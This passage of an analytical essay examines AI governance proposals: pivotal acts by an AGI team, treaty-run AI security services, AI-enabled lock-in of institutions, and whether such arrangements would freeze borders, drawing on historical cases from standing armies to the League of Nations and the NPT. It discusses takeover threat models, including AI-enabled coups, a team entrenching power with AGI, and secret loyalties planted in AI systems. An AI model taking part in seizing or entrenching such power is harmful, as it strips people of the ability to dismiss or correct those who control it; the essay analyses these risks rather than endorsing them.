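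Such a system would take years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours before an attack. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. A worse government might inherit the system after officials had used it scrupulously for many years. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might also forbid experiments that could show people a better way to live.

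Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, because nobody would then need to build a worse system in a panic. This is plausible, but anyone who wants to build a surveillance system could make the same argument, and the careful project's safeguards last only as long as later directors keep them. Bostrom explicitly declines to judge whether more surveillance and stronger global governance would be good overall.

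### The case against a single act

A legislature can cut a security service's budget, divide it among several agencies, or transfer it to someone else, as Parliament transferred the East India Company's army to the Crown. These remedies require someone other than whoever directs the service to have power. A laboratory that used an AGI to disable every competing project would have weakened the people best able to resist it, and might have no budget that anyone could cut.

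Rivals have ended many regimes that were intended to last. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war. It also cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A laboratory with no rivals would not face invasion, and if it came to govern the whole world, its subjects would have no other country to compare it with.

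Whether a pivotal act entrenches the team that carries it out depends on whether the team gives up its power afterwards. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a service's director has a 5 per cent chance of removal each year, while a team that keeps its AGI after a pivotal act has a 0.5 per cent chance. The director would still hold power after fifty years in about 8 per cent of cases, and the team in about 78 per cent. To lower its figure to 8 per cent, the team would have to give up its power immediately in nine cases out of ten.

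But a service's director could become as secure as the team. If he gradually disarmed the members who might remove him, his yearly chance of removal could also fall to 0.5 per cent. The pivotal act would then entrench power less, on average, if there was any chance that the team would give up its AGI.

### Acts that need upkeep

Burning the world's GPUs would leave the chip designs, factories and engineers needed to make more, so the team would have to act again whenever somebody resumed production. To know when, it would have to watch factories, shipments and electricity use all over the world, and it would then be directing a standing security service that no treaty had created.

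Bostrom writes that people cannot un-invent what they have invented. He considers a world in which nuclear weapons give an overwhelming advantage to whoever strikes first, and an international authority orders every state to dismantle them. The authority would need either inspections intrusive enough to guarantee that nobody rebuilt them or an arsenal of its own as a precaution. Keeping an arsenal might allow fewer inspections, but would leave the authority as the only party with nuclear weapons.

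A team could gain several years by destroying the chip factories as well as the chips, but it could avoid permanent enforcement only if something else ended the danger before the factories were rebuilt. For example, the fifty simulated researchers in Arbital's list might solve the alignment problem and publish the solution. Developers who wanted a safe AI could then build one, but the solution would not stop someone who wanted to build a weapon.

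Acts that give everybody a defence are the most likely to need no upkeep. In Bostrom's terms, a period of vulnerability ends when people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. If an AGI designed a cheap vaccine against all engineered viruses and published the recipe, each country could make its own, and the team could disband. This would work only if nobody had to watch or disarm other people for the defence to hold. Bostrom thinks there may be no such defence against nuclear weapons, and an AI that could invent new weapons might keep finding ways around any fixed defence.

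For dangers without such a defence, a team could carry out the pivotal act and then hand over the surveillance and enforcement to an international body. The act would then have become AI security services, and the body would need a way to remove whoever directs them.

### How AI could preserve an institution

Rulers have always depended on people who grow old and change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their claim is about technological feasibility, and they only briefly discuss whether anyone would build such institutions.

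An institution would first need a precise record of its goal. Written rules leave gaps. For example, it is hard to work out from the Bible what its writers would have thought of a new technology. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind that understood its purpose, and start a fresh copy for each difficult case. Storing the data several times would protect it from errors. If each of three copies independently had a one in 1,000 chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million.

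Keeping the goal unchanged in use is harder, because AI systems have to learn about the world, which might change their goals. The institution could frequently reset them to a version it had already tested. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it. Simulated crises could show whether a system would stay loyal. If the institution were worried enough about changes in its systems' goals, it could also forbid research that might cause them, including philosophy.

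The institution would also have to prevent people from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning a human-level AI to watch each person. They estimate that renting computing power comparable to a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022, or 87,600 dollars a year per person. That is about 626 times the 140 dollars in Bostrom's example. They cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If it kept falling at those rates, the cost would reach Bostrom's figure about 11 to 36 years after 2022. They think a dominant institution would probably need much less surveillance, mainly to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival force or settling space without permission.

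Natural disasters would be a smaller problem. Copies on several continents would survive any local disaster. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption threatens humanity mainly because dust could block the sunlight for years, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel. Biological pandemics would not affect them.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could store its goals and survive attacks and disasters, but less certain that AI systems could be made to share a goal and keep it. They believe this would be easier than the usual alignment problem, because roughly human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could take its time. This argument depends on the institution starting with uncontested military and economic dominance. An institution with serious rivals could not safely ban new technology or spend years testing each system.

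Their evidence about dictators also suggests that rivals matter more than age. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they cited it, indicated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Caplan, by contrast, thought the succession of leaders was the main source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. If Sandberg is right, an AI that never dies would do less to entrench a ruler than the removal of everyone able to overthrow him. Forethought adds that after an AI-enabled coup the leader could replace even his closest allies with AI systems, which would remove the people who usually have the best opportunity to overthrow him.

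Holden Karnofsky, who had used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but its argument still depends on technology that nobody has built. It also concedes that almost nobody might want to create an institution they could not later change, but adds that rulers could proceed in stages, securing their position for a few decades and then using that time to secure it for a few centuries.

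Drexler's limited services could make this easier. Finnveden and colleagues expect narrow AI systems to be useful to a stable institution because such systems are easier for their creators to predict. But an institution could also resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes. The methods that keep a director in office could therefore protect voters' right to dismiss him, if the people who set up the services chose this before he was strong enough to refuse.

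### Standing armies

English and American politicians debated a similar problem when they decided whether to keep an army in peacetime. Hamilton recounts in *The Federalist 26* (1787) that Charles II kept 5,000 regular troops on his own authority, and that James II increased them to 30,000 and paid them from his own revenue. After James lost the throne, the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent.

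In the same year, Parliament passed the first Mutiny Act, which let courts martial punish mutiny and desertion. It expired after a few months, and later acts usually lasted a year, so the government had to keep returning to Parliament if it wanted a disciplined army. Parliament let the law lapse for a few years after 1698, but a smaller army remained.

Parliament now gives its consent through a bill every five years (Ministry of Defence, 2026). The *Armed Forces Bill 2026* also covers military housing, reserve forces and discipline, according to the government's summary. Ministers still have to ask for consent, but the renewal has become a convenient time to pass other military legislation, and nobody expects Parliament to disband the army.

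An opponent of the proposed US Constitution who wrote as "Brutus" wanted a stricter rule. In an essay that Teaching American History publishes as *Brutus 8*, he quotes a speech by the British politician William Pulteney, who warned that if Parliament offended a popular general, "the army will dismiss the parliament". Pulteney argued that good officers were no safeguard because they could be replaced at any time. He was thinking of the army that Parliament raised and paid in the 1640s, which later turned on it.

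*Brutus 10*, from the same collection, warns that rulers might use an army to take more power, or that the army might overthrow them. Brutus recalls that an anonymous writer had urged American officers at the end of the Revolutionary War not to give up their arms until they received justice. Brutus believed the officers would have refused to disband if George Washington had supported the idea, and he did not want to depend on the next general's character. He proposed allowing peacetime troops only to guard arsenals and frontier posts or to meet a threatened attack, and only if two-thirds of the legislature agreed.

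The Constitution instead forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. Hamilton argued that this would force a regular public debate, in which the opposition would attack the spending and the states would warn the people of any abuse. He added that an army large enough to threaten liberty would take years to build, so a conspiracy to build one would have to survive several elections. Last Best Hope of Earth's *Constitution Sunday* (2023) notes that the clause still allows a standing army and asks whether Brutus would have approved.

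Some critics objected that a president with a strong enough army could keep it without asking Congress for money. Hamilton answered that a president would have no excuse for raising such an army in peacetime. He thought that if a war made one necessary, the danger to liberty would be a calamity with "neither preventative nor cure".

This answer gives little comfort about AI security services, because their director would always have an excuse. In the previous essay (*Federalist 25*, Teaching American History), Hamilton attacked the idea of allowing armies only in times of danger by asking, "Who shall judge of the continuance of the danger?" He also pointed out how easily a government could invent a threat. He was arguing against a ban with exceptions, but a vote every two years has the same weakness if legislators learn about the danger mainly from the director.

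Later events gave each side some support. The US Army has never overthrown Congress, as Brutus feared it might. But since the early 1950s the United States has kept more than a million people on active duty, in peace and war and through every change of president, without the public alarm that Hamilton expected.

Withholding money has not always stopped the US Army from operating. In 1877 House Democrats objected to the use of soldiers to support Republican governments in the South, and Congress adjourned without passing the army's budget. Soldiers went unpaid from July to November but kept serving and fought a war against the Nez Perce. AI services need no wages, so a director with his own power stations and a stock of spare parts might run them for years after a legislature had voted to stop funding them.

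### Expiry dates, divided keys and rotation

An expiry date gives members the most influence when they can safely let the deadline pass. If a lapse in AI security services would expose them to a catastrophe, they may renew the authority of a director they distrust. The director would know this and could refuse every reform until the last day.

The treaty could reduce this pressure by making the director's authority expire while the protection continued. The German parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor, so the country is not left without one. Similarly, the treaty could name a caretaker from another member state who would take over the services if the members did not renew the director's term. The caretaker's staff would need regular practice with the real equipment, which would be expensive and would give a second group access to very dangerous capabilities.

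Different powers could also expire at different times. Repaired software and vaccines, which give their suppliers little power, need no expiry date. The members might renew surveillance every year and permission to destroy hardware every month. If they failed to agree on renewing that permission, the services could still detect a dangerous project and warn its host government. Some attacks might succeed while the permission was lapsed, so the members would have to decide beforehand how much of that risk they would accept to keep control of the director.

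Bostrom suggests dividing control of a surveillance system, much as MacAskill would divide the keys to an AGI. Suppose nine states each hold a key, and the services need a certain number of keys every month to continue. Suppose also that each state has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly withholding its key in any given month, and a 20 per cent chance of being under the director's control. If the states behave independently, the results are as follows.

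| Keys needed | Chance of a mistaken shutdown each month | Chance that the director controls enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0.003% | 2% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| 9 of 9 | 37% | 0.00005% |

Requiring all nine keys would make capture almost impossible, but the services would probably stop by mistake within two months. Even with seven keys, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year is about 10 per cent. Six looks like a reasonable compromise on these figures, though a different estimate of either risk could change the answer. A two-week grace period would give states time to correct a mistake, but it would also leave a director they meant to remove in command for two more weeks.

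Rotation limits how long any one person can build up support. Rome normally gave its generals command for a year, but it gave Julius Caesar five years in Gaul and then extended his command for another five. By the end, his soldiers were loyal enough to follow him into a civil war. The Anti-Federalist Brutus stresses that the republic had appointed Caesar lawfully. The members of a treaty might make the same mistake by extending a director's term if the director seemed indispensable during a crisis.

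AI should make rotation easier in one respect, because a new director could use the same services and records immediately. But the old director might have left secret loyalties in the AI systems, so independent engineers would need to inspect them at each handover. Rotation would also do little for people outside the treaty, who would still have no power to dismiss a director.

The members could test these arrangements by having the caretaker run the services for a week each year, on dates the director did not choose. The test would reveal whether the director refused to hand over control or the caretaker could not operate the services. The members would be most likely to find a remedy if they held the first test while they still had their own inspectors and equipment.

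## Whether defensive stabilization would freeze the existing international order

AI security services could freeze every border where it stood when they began work, even if a new director took over every year. Drexler wants the services to be impartial, which in practice would mean stopping any attack, regardless of who makes it or who has the better claim to the land. If one country seized its neighbour's port in March and the services began work in April, they would stop the neighbour from retaking it by force.

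AI security services would protect wealth and governments in the same way. Impartial defence therefore favours those who are already ahead, since they have the most to lose from force and the least to gain from it. Peaceful change would still be possible, as when Czechoslovakia split into two countries in 1993. But anyone who benefits from the present arrangement could refuse to discuss changing it, with little consequence.

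AI security services could freeze borders, governments or the ranking of states by AI capability. Someone can want some of these frozen and not others. For example, a person who thinks nobody should ever move a border by force may still want dictators to fall and poor countries to catch up in AI.

### Frontiers under the League of Nations

After the First World War, the founders of the League of Nations tried to protect frontiers while leaving a way to change them. Article 10 of the Covenant, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, committed members to preserve one another's territory and political independence against external aggression. Article 19 allowed the Assembly, where every member had a vote, to advise members to reconsider treaties that had become "inapplicable" and conditions that might endanger peace.

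Article 10 imposed a duty, while Article 19 only let the Assembly give advice. Article 5 also required every member present to agree to most decisions. When the League's Council reported on a dispute under Article 15, the parties' votes did not count towards unanimity, but Article 19 had no such exception, so a country that stood to lose territory could apparently block advice to discuss it.

Bolivia tested the procedure early. It had lost its coast to Chile in a war and ceded the land in a 1904 treaty. In September 1921 it asked the Assembly to revise the treaty, as the Press Association's *League and Treaties* reported from Geneva. Chile's delegates answered that the treaty could not be inapplicable because the parties had already carried it out, and they objected to anyone using the League to recover surrendered territory. A committee of jurists then found that the Assembly could not itself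 modify a treaty, and Bolivia remains landlocked today.

China raised its unequal treaties with foreign powers under Article 19 of the League of Nations Covenant in the 1920s and got little more than a resolution confirming that members could ask the Assembly to discuss reconsidering a treaty. The Assembly never used the article to bring about a revision. The U.S. State Department's annotated text of the Covenant has notes on what members did under many of the articles, but none for Article 19.

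Some arrangements did change peacefully. The League had placed former German and Ottoman territories under mandates, which let countries such as Britain and France govern them under its supervision. Iraq's mandate ended in October 1932, when the Assembly unanimously admitted it to the League after Britain had recommended it for membership and the League's mandates commission had examined its progress. This is the best example of orderly revision under the Covenant, but it followed an Iraqi revolt against British rule in 1920. The cost of suppressing the revolt had helped persuade Britain to set up an Iraqi government.

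Peaceful revision can also be unjust. In 1939 France transferred the district of Alexandretta, part of its Syrian mandate, to Turkey under an agreement between the two countries in which Syrians had no say.

### Carr on order and revolt

The British historian E. H. Carr thought this problem had no purely legal solution. *Peaceful Change* (Carr, 2016), a chapter first published in 1939 in his book *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, begins with Edmund Burke's remark that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. If people cannot revise an order from within, those who suffer under it have reason to overthrow it.

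Carr distrusted appeals to a common interest in peace because nations can sincerely want peace and still disagree about the status quo. In a passage that Matt Domsalla quotes in notes on the book, Carr wrote that such appeals conceal the fact that some nations want to keep the status quo without fighting for it, while others want to change it without fighting.

Carr's model of peaceful change was the labour dispute. Employers had learned to bargain with workers partly because the workers could strike, and Carr thought that the possibility of war similarly pushed states to bargain. A state holding a disputed province, for example, makes a concession because it might lose more in a war if it refused. Many other realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, have also treated war as a major or even the primary mechanism of change, according to E-IR's *Realism and Peaceful Change*.

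Carr's main example of peaceful change, the Munich agreement of 1938, discredited him. The agreement required Czechoslovakia to give its German-speaking borderlands to Hitler, and Carr's first edition presented it as close to a model of peaceful change. Germany occupied Prague six months later, and Carr dropped the passage from the second edition. Kristensen (2021), in *Peaceful Change after the World Wars*, argues that scholars neglected peaceful change after 1945 partly because people confused it with appeasement, and partly because great powers with nuclear weapons cared more about stabilising the order than changing it. Kristensen (2019), in *‘Peaceful change’ in International Relations*, says the problem has returned as that order has come under strain.

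*The Law of Nations, Static and Dynamic*, an older article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2017, contrasts international law that only preserves the status quo with law that contains rules for its own change. It adds that even static law cannot prevent historical change. That was a safe assumption when nobody could enforce the law everywhere. If AI security services worked as well as Drexler hopes, a revolt against an unjust frontier would fail, and the state that benefited from the frontier would have no reason to bargain. Carr's warning would then apply mainly to the years before the services were ready, when a dissatisfied state might decide to fight while it still could.

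### Governments and the Troppau Protocol

Article 10 protected members only from outsiders. It did not oblige anyone to save a government from its own people, though an earlier agreement had.

In 1820 revolutionaries forced the kings of Spain and Naples to accept constitutions. That November, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared in the Troppau Protocol that a state that changed its government by revolution would lose its place in the European alliance if the change threatened other states. If the danger was immediate, the three powers would bring the state back into the alliance by peaceful means or, if necessary, by arms. Austrian troops put down the revolution in Naples in 1821, and a French army restored the Spanish king's absolute power in 1823.

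The three monarchs saw themselves as defending Europe. Their fear was reasonable, since they had just lived through the French Revolution and the more than twenty years of war it led to. They could also say that they treated all revolutions alike. Britain refused to join. Its foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, had already argued that the alliance was never meant to supervise other countries' internal affairs.

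A director of AI security services could reach the Troppau position without favouring monarchy. A rebel army that captures a capital might also capture its data centres and biological laboratories, which would endanger other countries. The director could protect the government for that reason alone, however badly it ruled. A narrower rule would let the services secure or disable the laboratories but forbid them to decide who governs. This rule would be hard to apply if the rebels' best chance of winning was to seize a power station that supplied both the laboratories and the government's army.

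The Troppau powers could not agree for long. Russia itself went to war in support of the Greek revolt against the Ottoman Empire, and Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830 because the great powers were divided and had troubles of their own. Revolutions survived partly because the enforcers were weak or quarrelled. AI security services that were well supplied and always operating would give revolutions fewer such chances.

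### A two-rank order for nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which had tested its first bomb just over two years before the cutoff. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

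In return, the other members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race, but it sets no deadline. The original treaty did provide one form of pressure, because after 25 years its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The nuclear states accepted a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process, but the other members could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

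The non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have long complained that the five nuclear members have not kept their promise to pursue disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. The treaty's review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

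India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. It tested a device in 1974, seven years after the treaty's cutoff for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, and tested weapons in 1998. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports nevertheless exempted it from their main restriction, largely at American urging. Carr would have recognised how a latecomer strong enough to ignore the rules eventually got better terms, while states that kept their promises did not.

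The treaty may still have been worthwhile for the countries it barred from having nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. A country without a bomb is probably safer if its neighbours have none either, even if five distant powers keep theirs.

An AI agreement that bars latecomers would be worse for them than a nuclear one in two ways. First, they would give up far more, because nuclear weapons are of little use except for threatening and killing people, while advanced AI may also design medicines and run much of the economy. Second, the gap between them and the leading group could widen even if the ranking stayed the same. If the leading group started with ten times the capability of the others and doubled it every year while a cap held the others at their starting level, it would have 320 times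 their capability after five years.

A cut-off date also encourages states to hurry. The forum post *towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that states facing permanent subordination may consider military action, even nuclear, before a rival crosses the decisive threshold. Katzke (2025) also lists great-power conflict as a danger of a race to superintelligence, but concludes that states can cooperate to control it. An agreement that admitted newcomers whenever they passed a safety inspection would give them less reason to race or fight. The leading states would have to accept the same inspections and more competitors.

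### If the services had existed in 1945

In 1945 about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers. The United Nations had 51 members at its foundation and has 193 now, mainly because most of those territories became independent, some after long wars. If AI security services had stopped every use of force from 1945 on, would the territories that fought those wars still have become independent?

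Much depends on whose use of force the services would have tried to stop. Indonesian nationalists declared independence in August 1945, and the Netherlands sent an army to recover its colony. Services that stopped both sides would have halted two large Dutch offensives, and the nationalists, who already governed much of Java, might have won sooner. In Algeria the result would probably have been different. France treated Algeria as part of its territory and for decades officially described the war of 1954 to 1962 as an operation to maintain order. Services that protected recognised governments and frontiers would have classed the Algerian fighters as attackers and the French army as police.

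The director would have decided the classification. Britain and France held permanent seats on the Security Council and would have expected a large role in any such body, but few of the people they ruled would have had any role in it.

Colonial rule depended on force. Impartial security services would have had to disarm the colonial police too, and no empire could have lasted long without its police. But the same standard would disarm every other police force, so no government would accept it. Any workable service must treat some force as lawful, and in 1945 the law mostly favored the empires.

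Many colonies would probably have become independent without armed struggle. India did so in 1947 after decades of strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, when the Second World War had left Britain nearly bankrupt. Ghana followed ten years later through elections. By 1960 both superpowers opposed the old empires, for their own reasons, and the General Assembly voted 89 to none, with nine abstentions, to call for an end to colonialism.

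These peaceful cases were linked to the violent ones, however. A naval mutiny in 1946 alarmed British officials in India, and France let most of its African colonies go in 1960, after it had lost in Vietnam and while it was fighting in Algeria. Violence mattered even more in the Portuguese case. Portugal's dictatorship refused to leave Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau, and fought rebels there for more than a decade. In 1974 Portuguese officers overthrew the government, largely because they were tired of those wars, and the colonies became independent within about a year and a half.

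So the services would probably have delayed independence in some places, perhaps by decades. They would also have saved many lives. Estimates of the deaths in Algeria's war of independence alone range from about 300,000 to 1.5 million. The services would have protected former colonies too, for example by stopping Britain, France and Israel from invading Egypt in 1956. Someone who approves of this tradeoff has to explain why the people still under colonial rule should have been the ones to wait.

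### Drexler's reply

Drexler's later essays offer an answer to the freezing argument, though they do not discuss decolonization. He thinks advanced AI could make countries much richer and much safer, and that their interests would then change. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* describes an outcome where great powers keep their autonomy and "unresolved conflicts no longer pose existential risks".

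*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives the economic half of the argument. In its example, two countries divide a fixed stock of resources equally. If one raises its share from 50 to 90 per cent, the other's falls to 10, so they have good reason to fight. But if AI could multiply the total by a thousand, a country that still had half would be 1,000 times as rich as before, and one that ended up with only 10 per cent would be 200 times as rich.

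Drexler measures the benefit on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of wealth is worth the same. On this scale, thousandfold growth is worth ln 1,000, or about 6.9, to a country whose share stays at half. Raising that share to 90 per cent would add ln 1.8, or about 0.6. Risking the first gain for the second would be foolish. He concedes that this argument holds only if leaders face the growth as a single large decision. If it arrived at 20 per cent a year, each year's growth would be worth about 0.18, and the larger share would again look like the larger gain.

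Drexler says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that wealth alone does not make anyone safe. He therefore also proposes defensive systems, deployed on such a scale that attacking becomes pointless, with inspections that let rivals confirm what the systems can do. This differs from a worldwide police force because, if each country had its own reliable defences, nobody would need to command all of them. A small state might then be as secure as a large one.

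Security of this kind could make concessions easier. Governments often hold land because an enemy could attack from it. Israel returned the Sinai to Egypt by 1982 under a treaty that kept most Egyptian forces away from the border and provided for observers. With better sensors and defences, other governments might give up buffer zones they now consider essential. A government that nobody can invade also has a weaker excuse for jailing its critics as foreign agents. Yet Egypt had attacked Israel in 1973, and that war probably did much to persuade Israel to negotiate, so the Sinai case supports Carr as well as Drexler.

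*Coercive Cooperation* gives illustrative payoffs for two powers. If they cooperate on defence, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. A state that thinks it would win a contest for dominance with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 200*p* − 100, which exceeds 95 only if *p* is above 97.5 per cent. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that no state can be that confident, because nobody knows how fast AI will advance or what rivals have in secret.

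But Drexler's value of 95 for the settlement is reasonable only if both sides are content with what they would keep. He admits in a footnote that his figures may undervalue "reclaiming sacred national soil". If a state valued the frozen settlement at only 50, it would prefer to fight at any chance of winning above 75 per cent. If it valued the settlement at 0, it would need only slightly better than even odds. Even if AI multiplied a country's food and energy a thousandfold, it could not make a second Jerusalem. Drexler also says that the desire for power over other people remains a problem.

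He proposes that a state which sees the advantages of mutual defence should press reluctant rivals to accept it, and suggests that a rival who understands the offer and still refuses may have hostile intentions. That suspicion is reasonable when the rival is a great power building an invasion force, but it would be unfair to a country in Bolivia's position, which might refuse only because it did not want its loss made permanent.

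His reply also works better for states than for the people inside them. Perfect defences would shield a murderous government from its neighbours. Against such defences, Tanzania could not have removed Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, and Vietnam could not have driven the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia that year. Both countries invaded for their own reasons, but the invasions ended mass killing.

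### What a peaceful route to revision would need

A body that hears demands for change would have to accept them from people who have no state, such as the Algerians in 1954, who could not have brought a case as a member of the United Nations. The body would also need the power to rule against the current holder of whatever is in dispute without the holder's consent, which the League's Assembly could not do.

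Replacing the pressure that war used to supply is the harder task. Members could make part of the gains from AI depend on obeying the tribunal, so that a government that ignored a ruling would lose money and technology but not its protection from attack. If growth were even roughly as large as Drexler imagines, this would be a severe penalty, and the new owners of a territory could afford to compensate the old ones. The rich members would be the hardest to penalise, because they would supply the technology.

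Strikes, boycotts and demonstrations would matter more than they do now, because they would be almost the only way left for people without a government to apply pressure. The treaty should therefore forbid the services from tracking or disrupting them. Strikes would still become less effective as AI took over people's work.

Fixed dates also help. The Treaty of Versailles put the Saar, a German coal district, under League administration for fifteen years and then required a vote. It took place on time in January 1935, with international troops present, and about nine in ten voters chose to return to Germany. Because the treaty required the vote, no one had to persuade the administrators to reopen the question. But Hitler ruled Germany by then, so a good procedure did not ensure a good result. The League Covenant required members to reconsider any agreed limits on armaments at least every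 ten years, but set no such date for frontiers. An AI treaty could require a review of both the frontiers it protects and the limits on training, with the limits on latecomers expiring unless the latecomers agreed to renew them.

### Whether a narrower pivotal act would freeze less

A pivotal act aimed only at dangerous AI would leave most of international politics unchanged. If a team melted the world's AI chips, Bolivia and Chile would have the same frontier and the same means of changing it, including war. Rebels could still overthrow a dictator. This is an advantage over services that block every use of force, though all the deaths those services would prevent would still happen.

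The treaty could limit AI security services in the same way.

| | Services that block all force | Services limited to dangerous AI | A pivotal act limited to dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontiers | Change only if the holder agrees | Change as they do now | Change as they do now |
| Governments | Safe from invasion, and from armed revolt if the services protect them at home | Rise and fall as they do now | Rise and fall as they do now |
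| Ranking by AI capability | Frozen if latecomers may not catch up | Frozen if latecomers may not catch up | One team far ahead for as long as it keeps its AGI |

The two narrower approaches differ only in the last row. A team that kept its AGI would replace the existing ranking with a much more unequal one. If it destroyed the AGI along with the chips, the leading countries would lose more than the others, although those with chip factories and experienced engineers would recover first. A treaty that the leaders helped to write would probably do less for latecomers.

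A narrow pivotal act could still change borders indirectly. Armies that relied on AI for targeting and supply would be weaker, and a neighbour with more soldiers and older weapons might attack. The team would then have to either let a war it had made possible continue or widen its mission to stop it. The director of narrow security services would also be tempted to widen the mission whenever a conventional war threatened a laboratory, but the members could require a separate vote before the director intervened.
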